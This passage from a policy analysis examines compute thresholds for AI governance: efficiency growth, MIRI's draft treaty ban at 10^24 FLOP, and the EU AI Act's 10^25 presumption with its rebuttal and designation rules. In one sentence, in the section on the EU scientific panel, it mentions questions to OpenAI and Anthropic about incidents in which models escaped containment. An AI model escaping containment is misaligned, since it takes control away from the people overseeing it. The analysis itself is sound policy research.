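There is also a more basic disagreement about how much of the progress at the frontier comes from efficiency. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributed 80 to 90 percent of the performance of frontier models to training compute. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the company's 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. The paper's data end in March 2025 and leave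 out reasoning models, so Kaplan's account deserves more weight for a treaty drafted now. His account suggests that a lasting trigger will be hard to design.

### Two years without an update

If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, an agency must divide its original trigger by g^t after t years to keep the same capability line. After two years, threefold growth a year lowers a trigger of 10^26 FLOP to 1.1 × 10^25. Sixfold growth lowers it to 2.8 × 10^24, and tenfold growth to 10^24.

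| Estimate | Growth per year | Range | A 10^26 trigger after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's team, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6 | 1 to 50 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparisons | 10 | 2 to 400 | 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | 10^24 |
| MIRI, overall judgment | 20 | 2 to 200 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

The ranges for the direct comparisons run from the lowest to the highest result, while those in the last two rows are intervals that the forecaster thinks have an 80 percent chance of containing the true rate.

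These are central estimates, and a conservative bound falls much faster. Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 around a best guess of 10 corresponds to a spread of 0.55 after one year. The worked example uses a similar spread, 0.5, so it could describe an agency that last measured efficiency a year ago.

If the growth rate is steady but unknown, the error compounds, and the spread doubles to 1.09 in the second year. The median trigger falls from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, while the 95 percent trigger falls from 1.3 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^22. 85 Nvidia A100 chips could do that much computation in a week at the speed Heim and Koessler give. If fast and slow years offset each other instead, the second-year 95 percent trigger is 5.4 × 10^22, which would hardly be easier to enforce.

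Even a well-measured rate can change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's published data on 13 of its models. From 2022 to early 2026, the models' loss on a sample of the company's code fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Larger training runs may account for part of this, so it is not a measurement of efficiency. Still, an agency that had extrapolated the earlier trend would have underestimated how fast loss would fall.

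Agencies could watch for such accelerations, but this would produce false alarms too. Ho and colleagues tested their benchmark method on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38 percent of the simulations that had none. They recommend using it to prompt further investigation. An agency that cut its trigger after every signal would often do so needlessly, and would then struggle to explain to the other parties why it wanted to raise the trigger again.

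The gap between the 95 percent trigger and the median one grows with the time since the last accurate measurement. An agency that recalibrated accurately every year could keep the two triggers within a factor of eight of each other. If it waited two years, the gap would grow to a factor of 62.

### The field's average and the differences between developers

Growth rates are averages across the field, so an agency could know them exactly and still be wrong about the developer it is dealing with.

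Mertens and colleagues collected the training compute of 809 models and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They used a regression to estimate how much of the difference in scores came from compute, release date, developer and everything else. Progress shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or three- to fourfold a year.

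The differences between developers were larger than that. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

Mertens and colleagues' estimates for ten major developers imply a spread of about 0.46, nearly all of the 0.5 in the worked example. The 41-fold gap between models implies another 0.63. Both figures are probably too high because they include errors in the data. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't publish the compute behind their models, so the study used a website's estimates. A developer's models also differ on purpose, since some are specialized.

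The spread may also depend on which capability the treaty covers. On a test of difficult mathematics, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 186-fold, compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the skills that governments worry about most, such as helping with biological weapons, and there is no particular reason to expect it to match the one for MMLU-Pro.

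Uncertainty about the average and differences between developers combine like the sides of a right triangle:

total spread = √(spread of the average² + spread between developers²)

Combining 0.55 for a year's ignorance of the average rate of progress with 0.46 for differences between developers gives a total of 0.71. This lowers the 95 percent trigger in the worked example from 1.5 × 10^24 to 6.7 × 10^23. Even if the agency learned the exact average through more research, the trigger would rise only to 1.7 × 10^24, because developers would still differ.

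The two kinds of uncertainty also have different effects. An error in the average shifts every judgment in the same direction, as the halved bias correction of 1977 did. If the true median multiplier were 30 when the agency believed it was 10, the 95 percent trigger would miss about 15 percent of dangerous runs instead of 5, and the median trigger would miss 74 percent. In the extreme case where the whole spread of 0.5 came from uncertainty about the average, the 95 percent bound would leave a 5 percent chance that every developer could get under the trigger, whereas in the earlier case one developer in twenty certainly could.

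Differences between developers produce both misses and false alarms, and the false alarms fall on the same companies year after year. A developer with a multiplier of 3, which is low but not unusual in the example, could use up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP without crossing the line, but the 95 percent trigger flags it at less than a twentieth of that. The developer can fairly object, but it can prove its case only by showing the agency how poor its own methods are.

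Reducing the spread helps far more than moving the quantile. If the agency could halve the spread from 0.5 to 0.25, the 95 percent trigger would rise from 1.5 × 10^24 to 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The trigger would then flag 12 percent of harmless runs instead of 32 percent and miss only about 3 percent of dangerous ones.

To do this, the agency would have to calibrate individual developers, as the test-ban negotiators had planned to calibrate individual testing areas. It could have each company train a small model under observation and compare the result with the reference method. But a company planning a violation could hold back its best methods during the test. And if the savings from good methods grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a small test would understate what the company could do with a large run even if the company took the test honestly.

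## The 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI would avoid much of this calibration by banning research that makes developers more efficient and setting a compute limit low enough to allow for most of the remaining uncertainty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty on these lines, with a commentary on each article. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition and hold vetoes over its technical body. No government has adopted the draft, but it makes the fullest case so far for a conservative limit.

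### What the draft bans

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Reported in advance, approved and monitored |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Before a run in the monitored band, the developer gives the technical body its code, access to its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. The technical body can later ask for copies of the partly trained model or pause the run.

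People can keep using models that predate the treaty, including the 50 to 100 that had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The technical body can permit larger training runs for purposes such as safety testing, self-driving cars and medicine. In an emergency, its director can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments accept it.

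The draft treaty limits compute, but it also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, a claim that a plain compute limit would not need. Credible evidence of such an attempt would entitle other countries to impose sanctions and, as a last resort, to launch cyberattacks or military strikes on data centers. An accused government would have five days to explain itself. In a dispute between the United States and China, either could veto a short-notice inspection, since the draft requires both to agree.

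Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests as a precedent, arguing that numerical limits prevent disputes over the meaning of words. But that limit still led to more than a decade of disputes over how to measure yields. The draft treaty should lead to fewer such disputes, at least at sites inspectors know about, because inspectors with access to the chips could count FLOP far more directly than American seismologists could measure Soviet explosions.

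### Why the authors chose so low a number

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says it would be better to limit capability directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. Nobody can predict from compute alone where the danger begins, either. Scaling laws, the main forecasting tool, predict how a model's prediction error falls as compute grows, assuming that algorithms and data stay the same. There is no reliable way to translate that error into real abilities, such as automating AI research. The paper therefore calls 10^24 FLOP "a gamble" that this much compute, with the methods available when the treaty starts, is too little for superintelligence.

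MIRI compares the choice to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. The analogy represents the uncertainty fairly, but it leaves out the losses that make the choice hard, because a driver loses almost nothing by stopping.

MIRI also wanted to allow for progress during the one or two years it expected to pass before the treaty took effect. At the old estimate of threefold a year, 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what 3 to 9 × 10^24 achieved in 2025. At the twentyfold rate that MIRI estimated a month later for catching up with existing models, 10^24 FLOP would after two years achieve what 4 × 10^26 achieved in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, nevertheless kept the same limits. If efficiency grows twentyfold a year, the capability they permitted grew more than fourfold in effective compute in the six months before the *Summary*.

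The argument rests mainly on irreversibility. Governments can later raise a limit that proves too strict, but they may never get the chance to lower one that allows a training run to produce a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also describe a less final kind of harm. Once a model exists that is dangerous merely to use, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones, which requires much more invasive monitoring. Blocking harmless runs also does some permanent harm, since a delayed drug comes too late for some patients, but governments can still correct the mistake.

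### How bad a miss would have to be

The Livermore rule for making accusations works for bans as well. Let p be the chance that a run just above the limit would produce a dangerous model. Banning such runs is worthwhile if

harm from a miss / loss from blocking a harmless run > (1 − p) / p

Scher and colleagues never give a value for p. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a treaty, but that figure applies to AI development as a whole, not to a run of 10^24 FLOP. The draft therefore has no stated quantile, and anyone who wants one has to assume values for some inputs.

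Suppose an official is unsure how much compute a skilled developer would need to build a dangerous system with the methods available when the treaty starts, and the official's beliefs about that amount follow a bell curve on a log scale. This single curve covers uncertainty about both where the capability line lies and efficiency. The implied quantile is then 1 − p.

| Median estimate of compute needed (FLOP) | Spread (powers of ten) | Chance that 10^24 is enough | Implied quantile | Harm ratio needed to justify the ban |
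|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 1 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 43 |
| 10^28 | 1 | 0.003% | 99.997% | 32,000 |
| 10^28 | 2 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 43 |
| 10^28 | 3 | 9% | 91% | 10 |

All of these inputs are invented, and none is MIRI's estimate. An official who puts the median at 10^28 could regard the 10^24 limit as a 91 percent or a 99.997 percent bound, depending on how far off the median might be. This supports the fog argument, because greater uncertainty makes 10^24 a less cautious limit.

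The ratio in the last column applies to a single run, while the treaty would block many. If 10^24 FLOP is enough for one skilled developer to build a dangerous model, it is probably enough for the others too. The chance of disaster therefore grows little with the number of runs, but the lost benefits add up. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs about $1 million. Suppose that each harmless model would have been worth $100 million to society and that the ban blocks 1,000 of them. The total loss is then $100 billion. At a ratio of 43, the ban is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model would do more than $4.3 trillion of damage, a few percent of annual world output. At a ratio of 32,000, the damage would have to exceed $3.2 quadrillion, or more than 25 years of world output.

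Most people consider human extinction worse than either. Anyone who thinks a miss could mean extinction should therefore accept the limit, unless they are extremely confident that 10^24 is far too little compute to cause it or doubt that the treaty would work. The case is much weaker for lesser harms. If the feared outcome were a cyberattack costing $1 trillion, the ban would fail the test even at a ratio of 43. The losses from a false alarm would also be larger than assumed here if it led to a military strike on a harmless project.

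The same argument would justify almost any limit, because the harm it weighs is extinction. With a median of 10^28 FLOP and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, a run of 10^22 FLOP still has a 0.13 percent chance of being enough. If a ban at that level also cost $100 billion, it would pay off if a miss did at least $74 trillion of damage, which is less than a year of world output.

One reader who replied to MIRI's post on LessWrong suggested that superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, which a single Nvidia H100 chip could perform in 27 hours. Nobody could enforce a limit that low, so the reader concluded that a plan should not depend on enforcing one. An author told another reader that the team had focused largely on safety analysis. But safety alone would have led the team to set the limit below 10^24, so they must also have considered the value of the models a lower limit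 would block and the difficulty of policing small runs.

### Holding efficiency still

To keep the efficiency multiplier from rising, the draft restricts research that would greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI, make chips more efficient, or let developers spread a training run across many small sites. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal.

Each country would create or empower an agency to punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in former AI laboratories. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical. Many more people may be able to make a useful discovery, since about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences.

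Inspectors would also allow only methods from an approved list in runs above 10^22 FLOP. A developer with a secret improvement could then use it only in a very small run or a hidden one. The list would also help by narrowing the differences between developers.

The technical body could check whether efficiency was drifting by testing models from the monitored band and comparing their capability with their compute. American seismologists had to work for years without this kind of calibration. But the sample would contain only declared runs that passed inspection, and a country with a secret breakthrough would not use it in those runs.

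Scher and colleagues describe three ways in which continuing research could undermine the limit. The steady yearly gains would come with warning, but a sudden advance might not. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress. A different approach to AI might need far less compute than today's methods, and they concede that the treaty would not be robust to that. Existing models can also improve without training, through better prompts or more computation per answer. The draft's list of restricted training methods does not cover prompting, although the technical body would watch for such gains.

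The halt could last for decades, so even slow progress would matter. If the restrictions failed completely and efficiency grew threefold a year, the limit would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP after ten years to hold capability constant. One H100 at full speed could perform that much computation in about five hours. If the restrictions slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, the limit would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, close to where monitoring now begins. Efficiency would have to grow by less than 26 percent a year for the limit to fall by less than a factor of ten over the decade.

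### What a low limit costs

MIRI's authors believed that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. If they were right, enforcing the limit earlier would have blocked 50 to 100 harmless models, including DeepSeek-R1, without preventing a catastrophe. The limit would block more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in 2025. MIRI's limit would rule out all the new ones, except any with special permission, and many smaller models.

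The draft treaty exempts existing models, so people would keep today's AI and lose only what would have come next. The exemption also weakens the treaty, because a developer could add up to 10^23 FLOP of training to an existing frontier model, which might produce something far more capable than 10^24 FLOP from scratch. The 10^23 limit on further training may therefore matter more than the better-known 10^24 limit in determining how capable AI becomes under the treaty.

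A low limit also requires monitoring many more sites. The draft would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to operate in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. Scher and colleagues estimate how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach the limit, and how soon governments could register them all after the treaty starts.

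| Cluster size (H100s) | Time needed for 10^24 FLOP | All such clusters registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes in its explanation of the limits that the 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable". A hidden cluster of 100 chips could finish a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in four months, but would need 32 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China, enough for at least a thousand such clusters.

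Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected that violators would spread a training run over several small or medium sites, and that inspectors might have to monitor even relatively small data centers. Monitoring would get harder if efficiency improved. After a tenfold gain, the limit would have to drop to 10^23 FLOP, which 16 unmonitored chips could reach in 73 days. The treaty's drafters considered whether inspectors could detect violations in practice, but gave this little weight when setting the limit.

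### Limits in other proposals

Other proposals set the threshold for a ban as much as a thousand times higher. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" that would stop large training runs. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would license large runs and ban only the largest. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the limits in eight proposals, four of which do not specify a number.

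| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing above (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^22 | 10^24 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10^25 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 | 10^27 |

All four proposals aim to prevent a catastrophe from frontier AI, so their aims explain little of the difference. They do differ in what the ban has to cover. Where regulators license runs between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, they can refuse the doubtful ones, and the ban only has to cover larger runs. This is closer to Heim and Koessler's advice that compute thresholds should prompt further scrutiny. But licensing cannot account for the gap, because MIRI's monitoring also begins a thousand times lower than the licensing in the other two proposals.

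Timing explains part of the thousandfold gap between MIRI's limit and the one in *Keep the Future Human*. MIRI allows for one or two years of progress at threefold a year, which accounts for at most a factor of ten. *Keep the Future Human* can start with a higher limit partly because its international agency could lower the limit later to compensate for better algorithms, though MIRI's technical body could do the same.

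MIRI also wants to keep new models below the 2025 frontier, which a limit of 10^27 would not do. It adopted this aim as a precaution and would accept more capable models if it knew where the danger began.

The rest of the gap must come from different degrees of caution or different beliefs about the danger, and we can't tell which from the limits alone. If an official with a median of 10^28 and a spread of 2 banned runs above 10^27, they would accept a 31 percent chance that a legal run is enough for disaster. If their median were 10^31 instead, the same ban would be as cautious as MIRI's 10^24 limit is with a median of 10^28.

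The 10^25 limit is less firm than the comparison suggests, because Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as an example of the figures that regulatory proposals often cite. They give more detail on how regulators would revise a limit, by running a broad set of capability tests and adjusting the limit when a new model matched an earlier level of performance with less compute. Regulators would also need a "substantial safety margin" because the tests are imprecise. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not specify the size of that margin, which would determine the quantile.

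## The European Union's 10^25 presumption

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains a compute trigger that already applies. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company behind such a model must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, but may dispute the presumption as a false alarm. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which allows it to catch risky models that the trigger misses, and it can change the threshold.

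A flag has much milder consequences here than under MIRI's draft treaty. The company may still train and sell the model, but it must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, these duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for older ones. The Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026. It can now restrict a model's market access and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

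### From compute to a presumption

The Act sets its capability threshold at "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* makes 10^25 FLOP a reason to presume that a model has them. Unlike the rules for plutonium accounting, the Act gives no error rate for this presumption. The figure was meant to pick out a small group, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) noted that only a handful of companies were then developing models with systemic risk.

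The presumption covers only general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only play chess or simulate the weather falls outside the rule, however much compute it used. A specialized model for designing viruses would presumably fall outside it too, though it could be far more dangerous than a chatbot.

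A developer has to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, and the notice has to give the estimate to two significant digits and explain how the developer calculated it. If the estimate is lower, the developer has to keep tracking the total through every later stage of the model's development.

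### Rebuttal

The European Commission's text of *Article 52* lets a company contest a false alarm by submitting arguments with its notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, usually because it is less capable than its compute suggests. The company bears the burden of proof. It should provide test results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters and training techniques.

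The Commission then decides whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It considers both how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP and what the model can do. Before rejecting the arguments, it must send the company a draft decision and hear its reply. The company's duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end, but the company must notify it again if the facts change substantially. A company cannot rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as ways of managing a risk that still exists.

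Companies should find the presumption easier to rebut over time, because the guidelines confirm that "most advanced" is not a fixed level. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might have been near the top in 2023 and far from it in 2026. But each company has to rebut the presumption again for each new model, through a procedure written for exceptions. If most flags are false, the Commission will have to review many "exceptional" cases or leave harmless models under rules meant for dangerous ones.

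No decision on a rebuttal appears to be public as of early December 2026, so nobody outside the Commission can say how strictly the Commission judges rebuttals. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already had one, so they presumably wanted something easier to use.

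### Designation and the case of DeepSeek-R1

The Act relies on designation to catch models that the 10^25 presumption misses. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

DeepSeek-R1 is the obvious example of a model the threshold would miss. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025, and its training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's figure. In DeepSeek's own tests, it roughly matched OpenAI's o1, one of the best models of the time, in mathematics and programming. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so R1 had a good claim to have them.

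The Act's duties were not yet in force, but a similar model could be missed today. The Commission interprets the Act as requiring developers to notify it only when a model crosses a compute threshold. A developer below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, even if its model is as good as any on the market. If the Commission notices the model and designates it, the developer's duties start on the day it learns of the designation. A developer that conceals a model above 10^25 FLOP owes those duties from the moment the model qualified, and risks a fine. This difference is fair to developers that didn't know whether their model qualified, but it also rewards planning a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

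The leading American companies rarely publish their training compute, so it is hard to tell whether later models have repeated R1's feat. Kaplan said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, which leaves open whether any used less than 10^25.

No designation appears to be public either. One of the two routes to designation, an alert from the scientific panel, could not be used until the Commission appointed the panel in June 2026, ten months after the duties began. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's work up to late November. The experts had contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped containment, and they were still deciding what to study first. The account mentions no alert about an undesignated model.

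The Commission's AI Office must already have some idea of which companies have models with systemic risk. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those companies received extra questions. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models, without trade secrets, but it is unclear whether the Commission has done so. Without a list, outsiders can't count the false alarms or the misses.

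### Which way the number should move

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the law. *Recital 111* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act states that the threshold should change over time to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and that capability tests should supplement it, but does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall.

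If the capability line is fixed, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. If the line moves with the most advanced models, improvements that every developer shares cancel out, and the threshold should rise with the size of the largest training runs.

Suppose 10^25 FLOP was exactly right in 2023, efficiency then improved threefold a year, and the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, the rate that Heim and Koessler cite. By 2026, a threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability should have fallen to 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and one meant to track the largest runs should have risen to 6.4 × 10^26, about 1,700 times higher. An unchanged threshold of 10^25 would be 27 times too high for the first purpose and 64 times too low for the second.

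The second figure is probably too high, because it would miss the Anthropic models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26. When leading developers gain more from better methods than from larger runs, the size of the largest run is a poor measure of the frontier.

The Act's definition describes a standard that changes over time, and most of the reported pressure has been to raise the compute threshold. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In November the technology lobby group CCIA complained that a package of amendments had missed the chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold", according to Euronews (2025). The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets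 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

The amendments became law in July as the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They did not change the procedures for rebuttal and designation or the threshold, which is still 10^25 in the official text of 27 July. No later change appears to be public.

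### How many models the threshold flags

To forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, Kumar and Manning first projected the total compute the world would use for AI. Historical data suggested growth of 6.3-fold a year, and a more detailed analysis suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the second figure three times as much weight, which produced an estimate of about 4.1-fold a year.

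They then assumed that 40 percent of this compute would go to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the following two years. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern of 2017 to 2023, and drew models at random until they had used it up. They also had to guess the largest run's share of each year's training compute, and let it vary from 5 to 50 percent.

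| Threshold | What the forecast counts | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | All models by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | All models by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | New models each year, 2025 to 2028 | 14 to 16 | 6 to 35 |

The fixed thresholds catch more new models every year, while the relative one catches a steady number. Historically, each tenfold range of model sizes has received about ten times as much total compute as the range below it, so each range contains roughly the same number of models. A relative threshold always covers one range, but a fixed threshold covers more of them as the largest runs grow. With 15 new models a year in each range and fourfold annual growth in the largest run, a fixed threshold would catch about nine more new models each year than the year before.

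These figures allow a rough estimate of how many models the presumption wrongly includes. Suppose a model counts as "most advanced" only if it was trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. By the end of 2028, the median forecast adds 135 models above 10^25 FLOP to the roughly 30 that existed in April 2025. At 15 a year, about 55 of these new models would meet that test. The other 80, or roughly 60 percent, would be false alarms by the Act's own standard. The true share could be lower, because a smaller model with unusually good methods may still be among the best.

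The counts may be too low or too high. The database behind them contains only notable models, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that 156 of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP qualified as notable. The database should miss a smaller share of models near the frontier. However, Kumar and Manning also count models that nobody offers in Europe, to which the Act does not apply.

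Epoch AI's May 2025 forecast started from the size of the largest training run instead of the world's total compute. Its median was about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Steady exponential growth between those dates would give about 120 at the end of 2028, which is higher than Kumar and Manning's median but within their range. Raising the EU's threshold tenfold would therefore roughly halve the number of models it catches by the end of 2028, but the total would keep growing. No later count from Epoch AI seems to have tested either forecast.

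A relative threshold would keep the Commission's workload steady and fit the Act's definition better, but it would not have covered DeepSeek-R1. The largest run in Kumar and Manning's data at the time was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24, just above R1's compute. A month later xAI released Grok 3, which used more than 10^26 FLOP and would have raised the threshold above 10^25. One company's decision to train a very large model would have relaxed the rule for every other company. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, a new model as large as today's largest would fall below the threshold in about 20 months, even if it were just as dangerous.

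### Heim and Koessler against Hooker

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly on grounds of timing. A regulator can know a run's compute before training starts, calculate it with little effort and, in principle, check it with the company that supplied the chips. Test results and user numbers may be better indicators of risk, but they arrive later. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter, though they accept precautionary restrictions above the threshold if regulators can lift any that prove unnecessary. The Act mostly follows this design.

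The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast to support rules based on compute thresholds, and that the thresholds could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had identified relevant challenges but neglected the limited purpose thresholds were meant to serve.

Hooker's warning about obsolescence has held up well. Within about two years of the Act's adoption, governments and companies were calling the 10^25 threshold outdated, and DeepSeek's R1 had shown that a leading model could fall below it. Heim and Koessler expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, but most later estimates of efficiency growth suggest that it is weakening faster than it seemed in 2024. They also considered thresholds hard to evade because cutting compute makes a model worse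 if the methods stay the same, but DeepSeek's methods were better.

R1 also complicates a narrower dispute over whether to count the compute for later training stages such as fine-tuning. The Act counts it, but Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore it. It was usually about 1 percent of the compute for the main run, and at most about 14 percent in the ordinary cases they knew of. DeepSeek made R1 by further training an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, and greatly improved its reasoning with a small fraction of the original compute. Adding that compute hardly changes the total, so counting later stages does not make the total a much better measure of capability.

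The case for a first filter is nevertheless stronger than R1 alone suggests. Mertens and colleagues attributed most of the performance of frontier models up to early 2025 to compute, and R1 used 40 times the 10^23 FLOP at which the EU starts to treat models as general-purpose. A lower first threshold would have caught R1 but raised many more false alarms. No one has found a better measure that regulators can obtain before training. Hooker was right that a fixed number would quickly become outdated, and a filter becomes less useful the longer it goes without adjustment. The EU made the Commission responsible for updating the threshold, but the Commission has left the original number in place.

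### Without a common regulator or court

The EU's procedures work because companies answer to a higher authority. The Commission decides on rebuttals, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The United States and China share no such authority. If one government presented evidence that a flagged run was harmless, its rival would judge that evidence, influenced by its own suspicions and interests. The burden of proof would also be harder to meet between governments, as it was for Iraq, because no third party could settle the question.

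A rebuttal would also reveal the developer's efficiency multiplier, which is what developers most want to hide. The Commission suggests providing the number of parameters and training examples, and notes that training compute is typically proportional to their product. A rival with those figures could calculate the compute and compare it with the test results to work out the multiplier. The list of training techniques might then explain how the developer achieved it. In Europe, this information goes confidentially to officials who must protect business secrets. Under a treaty, the recipients might include a government that the developer's own government is competing with.

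A flag under a treaty could also halt a run, whereas in Europe training continues while the Commission considers the arguments. Letting the run continue would be reckless if it might produce a model that nobody can control, but stopping it would make every false alarm expensive. A treaty body could fairly easily adopt the European rule of clearing a run provisionally on the basis of forecasts and withdrawing the clearance if the partly trained model turns out to be more capable than expected. Inspectors would then need to test the model during training.

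Designation would transfer much less well to a treaty. The Commission can find a model like R1 because its developer wants people to use it. A government that breaks a treaty can keep its model secret, and a treaty body cannot designate a model it does not know about. Designation could still catch an efficient model that a company released openly, but only after training had ended, when other countries might already have copies.

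The threshold would also be harder to update under a treaty. The Commission can change its threshold without new legislation, yet it had not done so a year after France and Germany had pressed for a higher one. The United States and China would both have to agree to any change in a treaty, and each would have the same reason as France and Germany to prefer a number that spares its own companies.

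## The 10^26 triggers and the frontier models trained below them

American rules set the compute trigger at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure. President Biden first used this number in an executive order in October 2023, and one federal rule and two state laws copied it.

| Rule | What happens above 10^26 FLOP | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | The developer reports its training plans, security measures and safety tests to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
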